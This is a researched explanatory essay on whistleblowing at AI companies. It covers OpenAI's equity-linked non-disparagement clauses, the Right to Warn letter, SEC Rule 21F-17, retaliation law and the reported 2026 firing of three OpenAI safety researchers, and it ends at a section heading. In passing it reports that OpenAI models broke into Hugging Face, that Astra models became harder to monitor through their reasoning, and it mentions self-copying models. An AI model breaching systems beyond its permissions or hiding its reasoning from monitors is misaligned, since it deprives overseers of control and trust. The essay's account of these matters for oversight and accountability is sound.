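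Part of this disagreement is about the word "could". Marcus tells his readers that AI will not kill all humans by 2030. Hubinger would agree that it probably won't, since he puts the chance at somewhat more than one in ten over a decade. Such a chance would be intolerable on Huw Price's principle that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. But the figure is Hubinger's personal judgement, and nobody can check it the way an engineer can check the failure rate of a valve.

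Benthall wants the warnings to be more precise. He treats risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability that the dangerous event occurs, the exposure is the value of what it threatens, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. People who warn about extinction are clear that everyone is exposed. Benthall complains that they name the hazard only as "AI", which covers everything from spam filters to machines that don't exist yet. A regulator needs a more specific description, because a stolen biological recipe and a model that copies itself onto other computers require very different safeguards.

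Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objects that Coxon did not answer the most essential question of what people are supposed to do. Coxon had floated a temporary ban on improving models, but he did not explain who would enforce it or how it would end. This is a fair criticism of a policy proposal but less fair of a warning, because the public is better off knowing about a danger even if the employee who first sees it has no idea how to remove it.

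Alarmism does harm even when it is sincere. If humanity survives to 2030, many people will conclude that Coxon was wrong, even though something with a one-in-ten chance usually doesn't happen. They may then pay less attention to the next insider, even one with better evidence. The most useful parts of the New York testimony were therefore probably the least dramatic. An inspector with access to a company's records could find out whether engineers still review the code that AI writes, and how many days OpenAI took to notice that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

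## Contracts that keep employees silent

When Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI of irresponsibility in September 2026, he still owned shares in the company. Before May 2024, a former employee who criticised OpenAI risked losing their shares, because keeping them depended on a promise never to do so. Few outsiders knew about the agreement because anyone who signed it also promised not to reveal it.

### How a company can use shares to keep people quiet

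A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids an employee from sharing confidential information, such as source code or unpublished test results. Technology companies almost always require one when they hire someone, and it usually applies even after the person leaves. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based only on public facts. Suppose a former engineer reads in a newspaper that her old company skipped a safety test, and she posts that the company is reckless. This would break a non-disparagement agreement but not her NDA, because she revealed nothing confidential.

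Companies usually pay for a promise not to criticise them. A departing employee might be offered three months' salary to sign, and if she refuses so that she can speak freely, she is no worse off than before the offer. But if the company threatens to take away something she has already earned, refusing could leave her worse off.

At AI companies, that is usually equity, meaning shares or similar units of ownership. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Quartz, although a few very large packages may have raised the average. Employees earn their shares in stages, and they normally think of vested shares as their own, like wages already paid.

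A Google employee can sell vested shares on the stock market. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so its employees often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell at a set price. The company decides when to hold one and may decide who can take part. It can therefore punish a critic by cancelling her shares, or by letting her keep them but excluding her from every sale.

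Either punishment can cost an employee much more than being fired. An engineer on $300,000 a year who is fired and finds a similar job after four months loses $100,000 in salary. If she has $2 million in vested shares, losing them costs her 20 times as much. The threat also works after she has left, when the company can no longer fire her.

### OpenAI's exit documents

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement of this kind. According to a passage from the article quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the agreement banned them from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

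Vox then published documents showing how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. The company's exit letter gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity, but in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign the first version, so OpenAI sent him one that instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called threatening to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

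### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. Time reported that he risked losing equity worth about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. By these figures, the family would have had about $350,000 or less left if OpenAI had cancelled the equity.

He couldn't know whether OpenAI would carry out the threat. If he had put the chance at one in four, refusing would have cost him $500,000 on average, and that average understates the harm to a family with so little else. In return he got only a limited freedom to criticise, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

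Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped make the agreements public, and within weeks OpenAI was releasing his former colleagues from theirs, so most of the benefit went to other people. An employee who thought only of her own finances would have signed, as most did. OpenAI later promised not to cancel the shares of people who had refused, so Kokotajlo seems to have risked the $2 million without losing it.

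### The apology and the release

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents make Altman's account harder to accept. He had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, which let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested shares to nothing and choose who could sell. Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Executives do sign long documents without reading every clause, but the equity terms affected much of what their staff earned. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI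 researcher, told a federal court in April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov's statement was part of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. NBC Los Angeles reports that OpenAI also promised to remove the ban from its standard exit papers and said it was "incredibly sorry" for acting so late.

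The release left out anyone whose agreement was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering "a majority" of past employees. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms, and they probably know the most. OpenAI also did not clearly give up its control over tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. This should reassure former employees who join a competitor more than those who criticise the company.

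### The Right to Warn letter

Less than two weeks later, a group of insiders asked the whole industry for more than OpenAI had conceded. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on advanced AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by blocking pay that has vested.
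2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

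The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated. Their concerns ranged from entrenched inequality to human extinction, covering both sides of a divide among AI's critics. They wrote that they were "not the first to encounter or speak about these issues", but did not name anyone who had.

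Of the 13 signers, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which suggests that the company's apology had not fully reassured them. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, as did Geoffrey Hinton, whom Whittaker had criticised for failing to support Google's dissenters when they were in a similar position.

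Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers called the company reckless without offering many details. It is reasonable to expect details in a warning, but the signers were mainly asking for permission to give one. OpenAI had released most former staff from its ban on criticism without lifting their NDAs, so they could now say that a safety test was inadequate but not necessarily describe its results.

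In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. OpenAI had also announced a Safety and Security Committee the week before, but VentureBeat noted that it included many of the company's directors. Neither the hotline nor the committee was the independent organisation that the signers wanted. OpenAI has since met some of their other requests in its 2026 policy on raising concerns.

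### Why an unenforceable clause still works

A court would probably refuse to enforce many of the broadest clauses, particularly against someone who had reported a crime to the government, but the clauses can still silence people. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report to Congress, the US Government Accountability Office interviewed four federal agencies and six organisations that work with whistleblowers or advise employers. Most of the organisations said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs discourage people from reporting. Employees may not realise that a court would reject the clause, and they would have to pay a lawyer to find out.

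Even an employee who fully understands the law may keep quiet. Suppose her lawyer says she has a 95% chance of winning if the company tries to cancel her $2 million in shares. The 5% chance of losing is an expected loss of $100,000, and fighting the case might cost another $150,000. She would be taking on these costs to warn strangers. If they deter her, the company may never have to go to court.

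A clause that forbids people to mention the agreement also prevents employees from comparing contracts or learning that someone else has successfully refused. If 50 former employees say nothing bad about a company, outsiders can't tell whether they are content or have signed such an agreement. In 2024 some people proposed that researchers keep a dated public statement that they were under no secret agreement, and take it down if they ever signed one.

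GAO also heard from officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that Shane Jones wrote to about Microsoft's image generator. They said that some potential witnesses had refused to cooperate, or had limited what they said, because of an NDA. Other witnesses talked only after notifying the company under investigation, as their agreements required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. The FTC has said publicly that it considers contract terms that impede its investigations unenforceable, but this has evidently not been enough to get all witnesses to talk freely.

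None of GAO's evidence is specific to AI, and six organisations are a small sample. Employees at AI companies can afford lawyers more easily than most workers, but they also have more equity to lose.

### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

If an unenforceable clause still keeps employees silent, a law that merely lets them ignore it will not help much. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, goes further. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from telling SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. The ban covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such reports. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* still listed the rule in June 2026.

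The SEC has read the rule to mean that a company can break it through the wording of a contract alone. In the first case, in 2015, the engineering firm KBR had told witnesses in internal investigations that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without permission from its lawyers. The SEC knew of no employee whom this had stopped from reporting, but KBR paid a $130,000 penalty. *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower, presents the case as the precedent for later ones. By 2023 the SEC was also objecting to an employer that gave separation pay only to people who declared that they had filed no complaint with a federal agency (National Law Review (2023)).

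Whistleblowers used this rule against OpenAI. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, they told the SEC's chair about a formal complaint alleging that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who shared the letter, said the agreements appeared to chill people's right to speak up and be paid for it. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, so a contract that makes employees give up these awards removes a reason to report.

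Grassley (2024) then asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and how many employees had asked it for permission to give information to federal authorities. Five other senators also asked about the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News. OpenAI told the *Washington Post* that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The SEC normally keeps investigations confidential, so outsiders often can't tell what it has done with a complaint.

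Rule 21F-17 gives safety warnings limited protection because it covers possible violations of securities law, such as a company telling investors that it ran a safety test it had skipped. A researcher who thinks her company is training models recklessly but has been truthful with investors has nothing to report to the SEC. The company can also comply by adding a sentence to its contracts that exempts reports to the agency, while still forbidding her to talk to journalists.

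The penalties are also small for a large AI company. GAO counted 32 actions over impeded reporting between 2011 and November 2024, with a top penalty of $18 million. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when the complaint was filed against it, so that penalty would have been about 0.02% of its value. The rule may still deter companies that dislike publicity or want to avoid trouble before going public.

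The SEC's rule also depends on the agency's willingness to enforce it. The SEC brought 67 enforcement actions of all kinds in the six months to March 2026, down from 201 in the same period a year earlier (Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller, *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions*, 2026). These totals do not show whether cases about NDAs also fell. Some lawyers question whether the SEC had the authority to make the rule, although a federal court in New York rejected that argument, according to National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024).

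### Other companies, and what had changed by 2026

Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have used these agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said that the company was removing them from its standard agreements, that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had, and that it would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), to stop promoting a memoir that criticised the company, because her 2017 severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause.

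Outsiders rarely see a company's current contracts, so the behaviour of former staff is some of the best evidence of what those contracts allow. Coxon's criticism of OpenAI is encouraging, and so is that of Andrew Ho, a researcher who left the company in July 2026 and told his former colleagues the next day that AI companies were overvalued. In *‘I’m just stuck’*, he told Roytburg (2026) that he could not sell his roughly $700,000 in OpenAI shares until after the company's stock market listing and the lockup that follows, during which insiders may not sell.

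Ho's case shows that restricting share sales does not alone silence people. He had to wait to sell his shares whether or not he spoke, so he lost nothing by speaking, except perhaps some of their value. The restriction becomes a threat when the company can lift it for loyal employees and keep it for critics. But Ho was predicting a fall in the share price, not accusing anyone of endangering the public, so his case wasn't a very hard test of OpenAI's tolerance for criticism.

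Stock market listings should weaken this form of leverage. Once the lockup ends, a former employee can sell her shares through any broker, and the company can no longer exclude her from share sales. Employees with unvested shares have less protection, because a company can dismiss them before the next batch vests. Bills in Congress would void some restrictive clauses, whatever the company's policy.

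### The case for confidentiality, and where it stops

AI companies have stronger reasons for secrecy than most employers. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. An employee who published a model's weights to prove that it was dangerous would cause the harm she feared. Some test findings are just as dangerous to publish.

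Leaks can also make companies less safe over time. An executive who expects every worrying test result to reach a newspaper will show the results to fewer people, so fewer people will be able to notice a mistake. Hilton and colleagues accepted much of this case, agreeing that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an internal or regulatory process if an adequate one exists.

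These arguments support NDAs but not non-disparagement agreements, since a person can criticise a company without revealing anything confidential. Defamation law already deals with false statements that damage a reputation, which weakens the argument that companies need these agreements to stop bitter former employees from spreading falsehoods. A promise of mutual silence seems more acceptable when it settles a private dispute, both sides have lawyers and the company pays for it with money the employee wasn't already owed. Even then, it should leave people free to discuss dangers to the public.

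It is harder to say what an NDA should cover. A researcher might find that a model due for release next week will explain how to make a nerve agent. She could publicly call the release reckless without revealing a secret, but publishing the prompts she used would help anyone who wants the instructions. Her company is right to forbid that, though a regulator who can store the prompts securely should still be able to see them.

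The difficult case is when she says publicly that the model failed the company's own test. The result is confidential, but it would do little to help a competitor or an attacker, and customers would certainly want to know. Under the fourth principle, she could reveal it once other processes had failed. A company would object that this lets her decide what counts as failure, when the process may have worked and she simply lost the argument. An independent organisation with the right expertise could judge between them, which is a good reason to create one before a dispute arises.

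## Telling retaliation from ordinary dismissal

A company can still fire a critic even if it can't threaten her shares. In almost every US state, an employer may dismiss someone for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The law does forbid dismissing someone for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. When a person is dismissed after making such a report, the two sides usually agree on what the company did but dispute its reason.

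### What the employee has to prove

The details vary between laws, but a retaliation claim usually has four elements:

1. The employee made a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law shields because of its content, its recipient and what she believed.
2. The employer knew about the disclosure.
3. The employer did something harmful to her, such as firing her, demoting her or cutting her pay.
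4. The disclosure helped to cause the harmful act.

A claim fails if any one of these elements is missing. A researcher who spends a year arguing that her company trains models too fast may not have made a protected disclosure if the relevant law covers only reports of illegal conduct. And the company can't have fired her for writing to a regulator if she wrote anonymously and it never found out.

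If a manager who resents a report persuades an executive to dismiss its author, courts often hold the company responsible even if the executive had never heard of the report. Lawyers call this the "cat's paw" theory, after a fable in which a monkey talks a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire.

### Two tests of causation

Causation is usually the hardest element, and the result can depend on which test the court applies. Suppose an evaluator tells a regulator in March that her company misreported a safety test. In May, security staff discover that she has sent two confidential files to her personal email, which the company forbids. Her director, who knows about the report, writes to a colleague that she has been nothing but trouble since March, then fires her and cites the files. Over the previous three years, the company caught six other people sending files home. It fired three and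 warned three.

Under the "but-for" test, she must show that she would probably have kept her job if she had never gone to the regulator, and she loses if the jurors can't decide. The director's message helps her. But the company fired half of the people who did the same thing without reporting anyone, so he might well have fired her anyway.

Under the "contributing factor" test, she only has to show that her report played some part in the decision, and the message probably shows that. The company must then prove that it would have fired her anyway, so this time it loses if the jurors can't decide. It usually needs "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a demanding standard, and it will probably fail because it gave three of six people only a warning.

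If the company had fired all six, it would have a good defence under either test, because retaliation claims are much weaker against employers who enforce their rules consistently.

Federal discrimination law has required but-for causation in retaliation cases since a 2013 Supreme Court decision. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, uses the contributing-factor test, as does California's general whistleblower law.

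### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray worked at the Swiss bank UBS, writing research for investors. US federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor in December 2011 and again in January 2012 that two leaders of a trading desk had pressed him to slant the reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a very strong review, then recommended removing him from the headcount. UBS fired him in February 2012, saying it was cutting costs.

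A jury found for Murray under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act and awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that a whistleblower must prove that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that his employer was hostile to him for making it. A report can contribute to a decision even when the manager means well, as in the court's example of moving a whistleblower to a job with fewer reporting duties in the belief that he would be happier there.

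The ruling makes part of the claim easier to prove, since few managers write down their feelings about a whistleblower. But in February 2025, 13 years after Murray lost his job, the appeals court threw out the verdict again and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had described a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect" the decision, and two of the three appeals judges thought this let jurors find for Murray without deciding that his report had actually affected it.

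### The three OpenAI researchers and their work

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes what each of them did at the company.

Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can spot a model's bad intentions by reading its written reasoning. He helped look into why OpenAI's Astra models had become less monitorable. After the Hugging Face breach, he was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate.

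Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He also worked on the breach investigation and was trying to get several companies to promise not to build models they couldn't monitor. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing", which appears in the July letter on slowing development that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

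Their work required them to talk regularly with people outside OpenAI, some of whom the company had invited in. Huo reports that OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the breach.

### The investigation and OpenAI's reasons

On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about Astra's design, which reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on the investigation. In September, security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The staff suspected them of passing details of model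 designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in the chats with Greenblatt.

OpenAI said on the day of the dismissals that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations. It told Huo that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

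OpenAI answered the open letter on 9 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust, beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and praised their willingness to challenge ideas.

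Loss of trust is not a very informative reason for a dismissal, because a company can lose trust in someone for giving away a trade secret or for repeatedly telling outsiders things that embarrass it.

### What each researcher said

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, the company blamed how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said or done wrong and gave him nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation while he worked on it, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

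Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any. According to the letter, he had discussed his work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department never did. Her own messages and the executive's appeared together. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

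All three denied being the source for The Information's article. They argued they had no motive, because the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is plausible but not conclusive, since someone who wanted limits might have hoped publicity would help. They had also heard a rumour about a leaked memo to the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

### The letter's requests and what followed

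Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's safety committee. They asked the company to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They feared the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to limit METR's access.

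OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It gave Huo an internal memo making the same point, which it said it had sent to staff the day before the three published their letter. This is weak evidence against the idea that the company fired them for their opinions. But a company can easily say it agrees with a recommendation, and how much access the assessors get will be better evidence. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

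On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. A letter like this can draw attention to a dismissal, but it does not compel a company to hand over its records.

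### Applying the elements to the OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI says it dismissed all three, so the harmful act is undisputed. It also clearly knew about much of their outside work, because it had assigned Korbak to deal with METR. Whether it knew about a protected disclosure depends on whether any of them made one.

That is less clear than the publicity suggests. The three wrote their open letter after the dismissals, so it can't be the disclosure that caused them. In it they describe years of safety research, contact with evaluators and a campaign for industry-wide commitments, but they don't identify a report of lawbreaking or of a specific danger for which OpenAI punished them. Such reports may exist. Korbak, for instance, may have made a legally protected disclosure to METR about the breach, but the public doesn't know what he told it. Explaining a company's records to an evaluator it has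 hired is also ordinary work, and courts differ on when doing one's job counts as whistleblowing.

The evidence on what caused the firings is mixed. The leak investigation began after a newspaper-style exposé of a secret design, which most companies would have investigated regardless of who worked there. Hundreds of the fired employees' colleagues also signed the July letter, so wanting slower development can't alone have been enough to get someone fired.

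On the other side, the three were unusually close to outside safety groups, and OpenAI dismissed them about a month after METR published its detailed report on the breach. The company's explanations also don't fully match. Korbak says it gave him only one reason, his communication with METR, while its public statements described a wider pattern. In court, an employer's changing explanation can be evidence that the stated reason is a pretext. But OpenAI may have told Korbak less than it knew, and the only account of his exit meeting is his own.

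Balesni's account raises another possibility, that OpenAI dismissed him for speaking too much to safety organisations. If it did, it is hardly in doubt that his disclosures caused the dismissal, and the argument would be about whether he had a legal right to make them. An employer can lawfully fire someone for disclosing a trade secret to a friend at a non-profit, even if the employee and the friend both care deeply about safety.

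Wang's claim would depend on more ordinary evidence. Email logs should show when she opened the message, and IT records should show whether she had asked for her access to be removed. If both support her, it would then matter how OpenAI treats other employees who open the wrong email and report it at once. If it normally does nothing, her dismissal needs another explanation, though retaliation would be only one possibility.

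The disappearing messages also prove little. They look suspicious in a leak investigation, but many Signal users turn them on for privacy. The deleted chats would have helped whichever side is telling the truth, but the researchers can no longer use them to clear themselves and OpenAI can't use them to show a leak.

A court would want to see the rules on outside contact in force that summer, why the investigators chose these three phones, and how OpenAI treated other staff who had talked to METR or Redwood. None of this is public, so it is too early to call the dismissals retaliation or to accept that they were ordinary discipline.

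### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had fired a safety researcher for allegedly leaking information before. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on its team for controlling superhuman AI until April 2024. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. Most of the details come from Aschenbrenner himself, as thezvi acknowledged at the time in *OpenAI #8*.

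Aschenbrenner had also written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with some directors. He says OpenAI gave him a formal warning for that, and later told him the memo was why it was firing him over the document rather than warning him again. If this is accurate, his case meets even the but-for test, because without the memo he would have kept his job. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure, and no court has examined either account.

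Even if he could prove his account, he would still have to show that the memo was a protected disclosure. Poor security at a private company is worrying but not necessarily illegal.

### Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister led the OpenAI team that wrote the rules for using its products. The company fired her in January 2026, after she opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had told colleagues the company couldn't keep such content away from teenagers well enough and wasn't doing enough to block material that sexually exploits children.

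OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false" (KFGO). The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

No evidence for the allegation is public, so readers have no basis for believing or dismissing it. If true, it would give the company a strong defence, because conduct towards a colleague is harder to connect with her warnings than leaking would be. If she sued, her lawyers would want to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether people who had lost patience with her objections took part in the decision. As with Aschenbrenner, the public has only two short, incompatible accounts.

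### Robert Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel's allegations are more detailed because he put them in a legal complaint. He was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. In a federal suit filed in November 2025, he alleged that he had warned the chief executive that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He said one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that the company had shown investors a safety plan and gutted it after they invested.

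According to the suit, Figure fired him in September 2025, days after his most direct written complaints, and cited a change in business direction. The company told journalists that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods, which it would discredit in court.

As alleged, this is the clearest of the cases. Gruendel describes specific warnings about physical danger, says he sent them in writing to the company's head, and lost his job within days. If Figure did give him one reason and the press another, a jury might see that as evidence of retaliation. But a complaint gives only one side's version, and an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could also start writing careful memos. Gruendel's performance reviews from before he complained would help to distinguish retaliation from dismissal for poor work.

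Gruendel asked for damages and a jury trial. Federal civil cases often take two years or more to reach trial, so the public may still be waiting for a verdict long after the robots have gone on sale, even if the claim is strong. Many disputes settle first, and outsiders can't tell from a confidential settlement who was right.

### Why both sides struggle to prove their case

An employer often has good reasons to say little about a dismissal. Publishing a personnel file could expose other employees, including those who made complaints, and a false accusation could lead to a defamation suit. In a leak case, explaining what someone leaked might disclose it again. OpenAI could be right about Korbak and Balesni and still be unable to prove it in public.

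But these reasons don't prevent an employer from telling the person it is firing why. Korbak already knows whatever he told METR, so OpenAI could have described the violation to him in writing without revealing a secret. Balesni publicly invited the company to send the three its specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't. A written explanation would also commit the company to one version of events, which is useful to an employee and may be why lawyers advise against it.

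The employee can talk more freely, at least about her own conduct, but she wasn't in the room when managers decided to fire her. She knows that the dismissal followed her warning, and may naturally assume that the warning caused it. The manager's private messages might show that he had been planning for months to cut her job, or that, the morning after her warning, he went looking for a rule she had broken.

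If a dismissed employee sues, her lawyers can demand the company's internal messages about her dismissal. But suing is expensive, and her employer may have made her agree to private arbitration, where the public won't see the evidence. She also can't safely collect the evidence herself before she leaves. Google used Margaret Mitchell's attempt to do so as part of its case for firing her.

An outside investigator whom both sides accept could read the file without publishing it and report whether the company had applied its rules consistently. OpenAI has already given METR confidential records of a far more sensitive incident, so some of what this would need is in place. METR could not be the investigator here, because it was a party to the disputed conversations.

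### The chilling effect on colleagues

A dismissal can discourage remaining employees from speaking up, whatever the company's reason for it. Korbak and co-authors wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang said that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

The last part of Wang's remark is probably the most important. If OpenAI had announced that it fired someone for sending a model's design to a competitor, other researchers would know what to avoid. OpenAI has not described the violations, so a cautious employee has to guess what is forbidden and may stop talking to METR. A company has every right to deter leaks, but an unclear rule will also deter legitimate conversations.

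OpenAI had faced this complaint before. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a chilling effect on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, which he connected with the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. But he had already left the company by then, and he and the three dismissed researchers were describing other people's fears. Their accounts are reasonable as anecdotes but poor evidence of how common those fears are.

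The effect would be difficult but possible to measure directly. If OpenAI published the monthly share of hotline reports made anonymously, from several months before the dismissals to several months after, a rise would be one sign of fear.

Researchers could also ask employees whether they have kept quiet about safety concerns, though frightened people may not answer honestly. One solution is a list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend", and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I kept quiet about a safety concern this month because I feared the consequences." If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30% of the second group kept quiet, though nobody has revealed which statements were true of them. The method needs many respondents. Even with 400, the margin of error would typically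 be around 20 percentage points either way, so the survey could detect widespread fear but not a modest change.

Comparing OpenAI with similar companies would help separate the effects of the dismissals from those of other events in autumn 2026. AIWI's planned survey could provide that comparison if it were repeated. Public behaviour is another measure. If as many Anthropic employees signed a future joint letter as signed July's, but only 150 from OpenAI did, fear would be one obvious explanation, although the letter's wording and changes in the workforce would matter too.

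The only public evidence from after the dismissals is indirect. The insiders who described unreleased models to a journalist in November were evidently not too frightened to talk, but they withheld their names, whereas hundreds of OpenAI employees had put their names to a letter in July. Criticising an employer to the press is much riskier than signing a letter that its chief scientist has also signed, so the difference may have little to do with the dismissal of the three researchers.

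## What the law protects

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the law protects the kind of report she made. As the "Right to Warn" letter complained, most US laws covering private companies protect reports of lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry people at AI companies involve no lawbreaking.

Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for industries such as aviation, nuclear power, mining and food. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that AI has no such law. They add that 44 states let people sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, but that courts have wanted the person suing to identify a specific statute the employer broke. Some employees have therefore tried to fit safety concerns into securities law. In the 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI, the complainants argued that a company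 misleads investors when it breaks its public promises about safety.

### California's two laws

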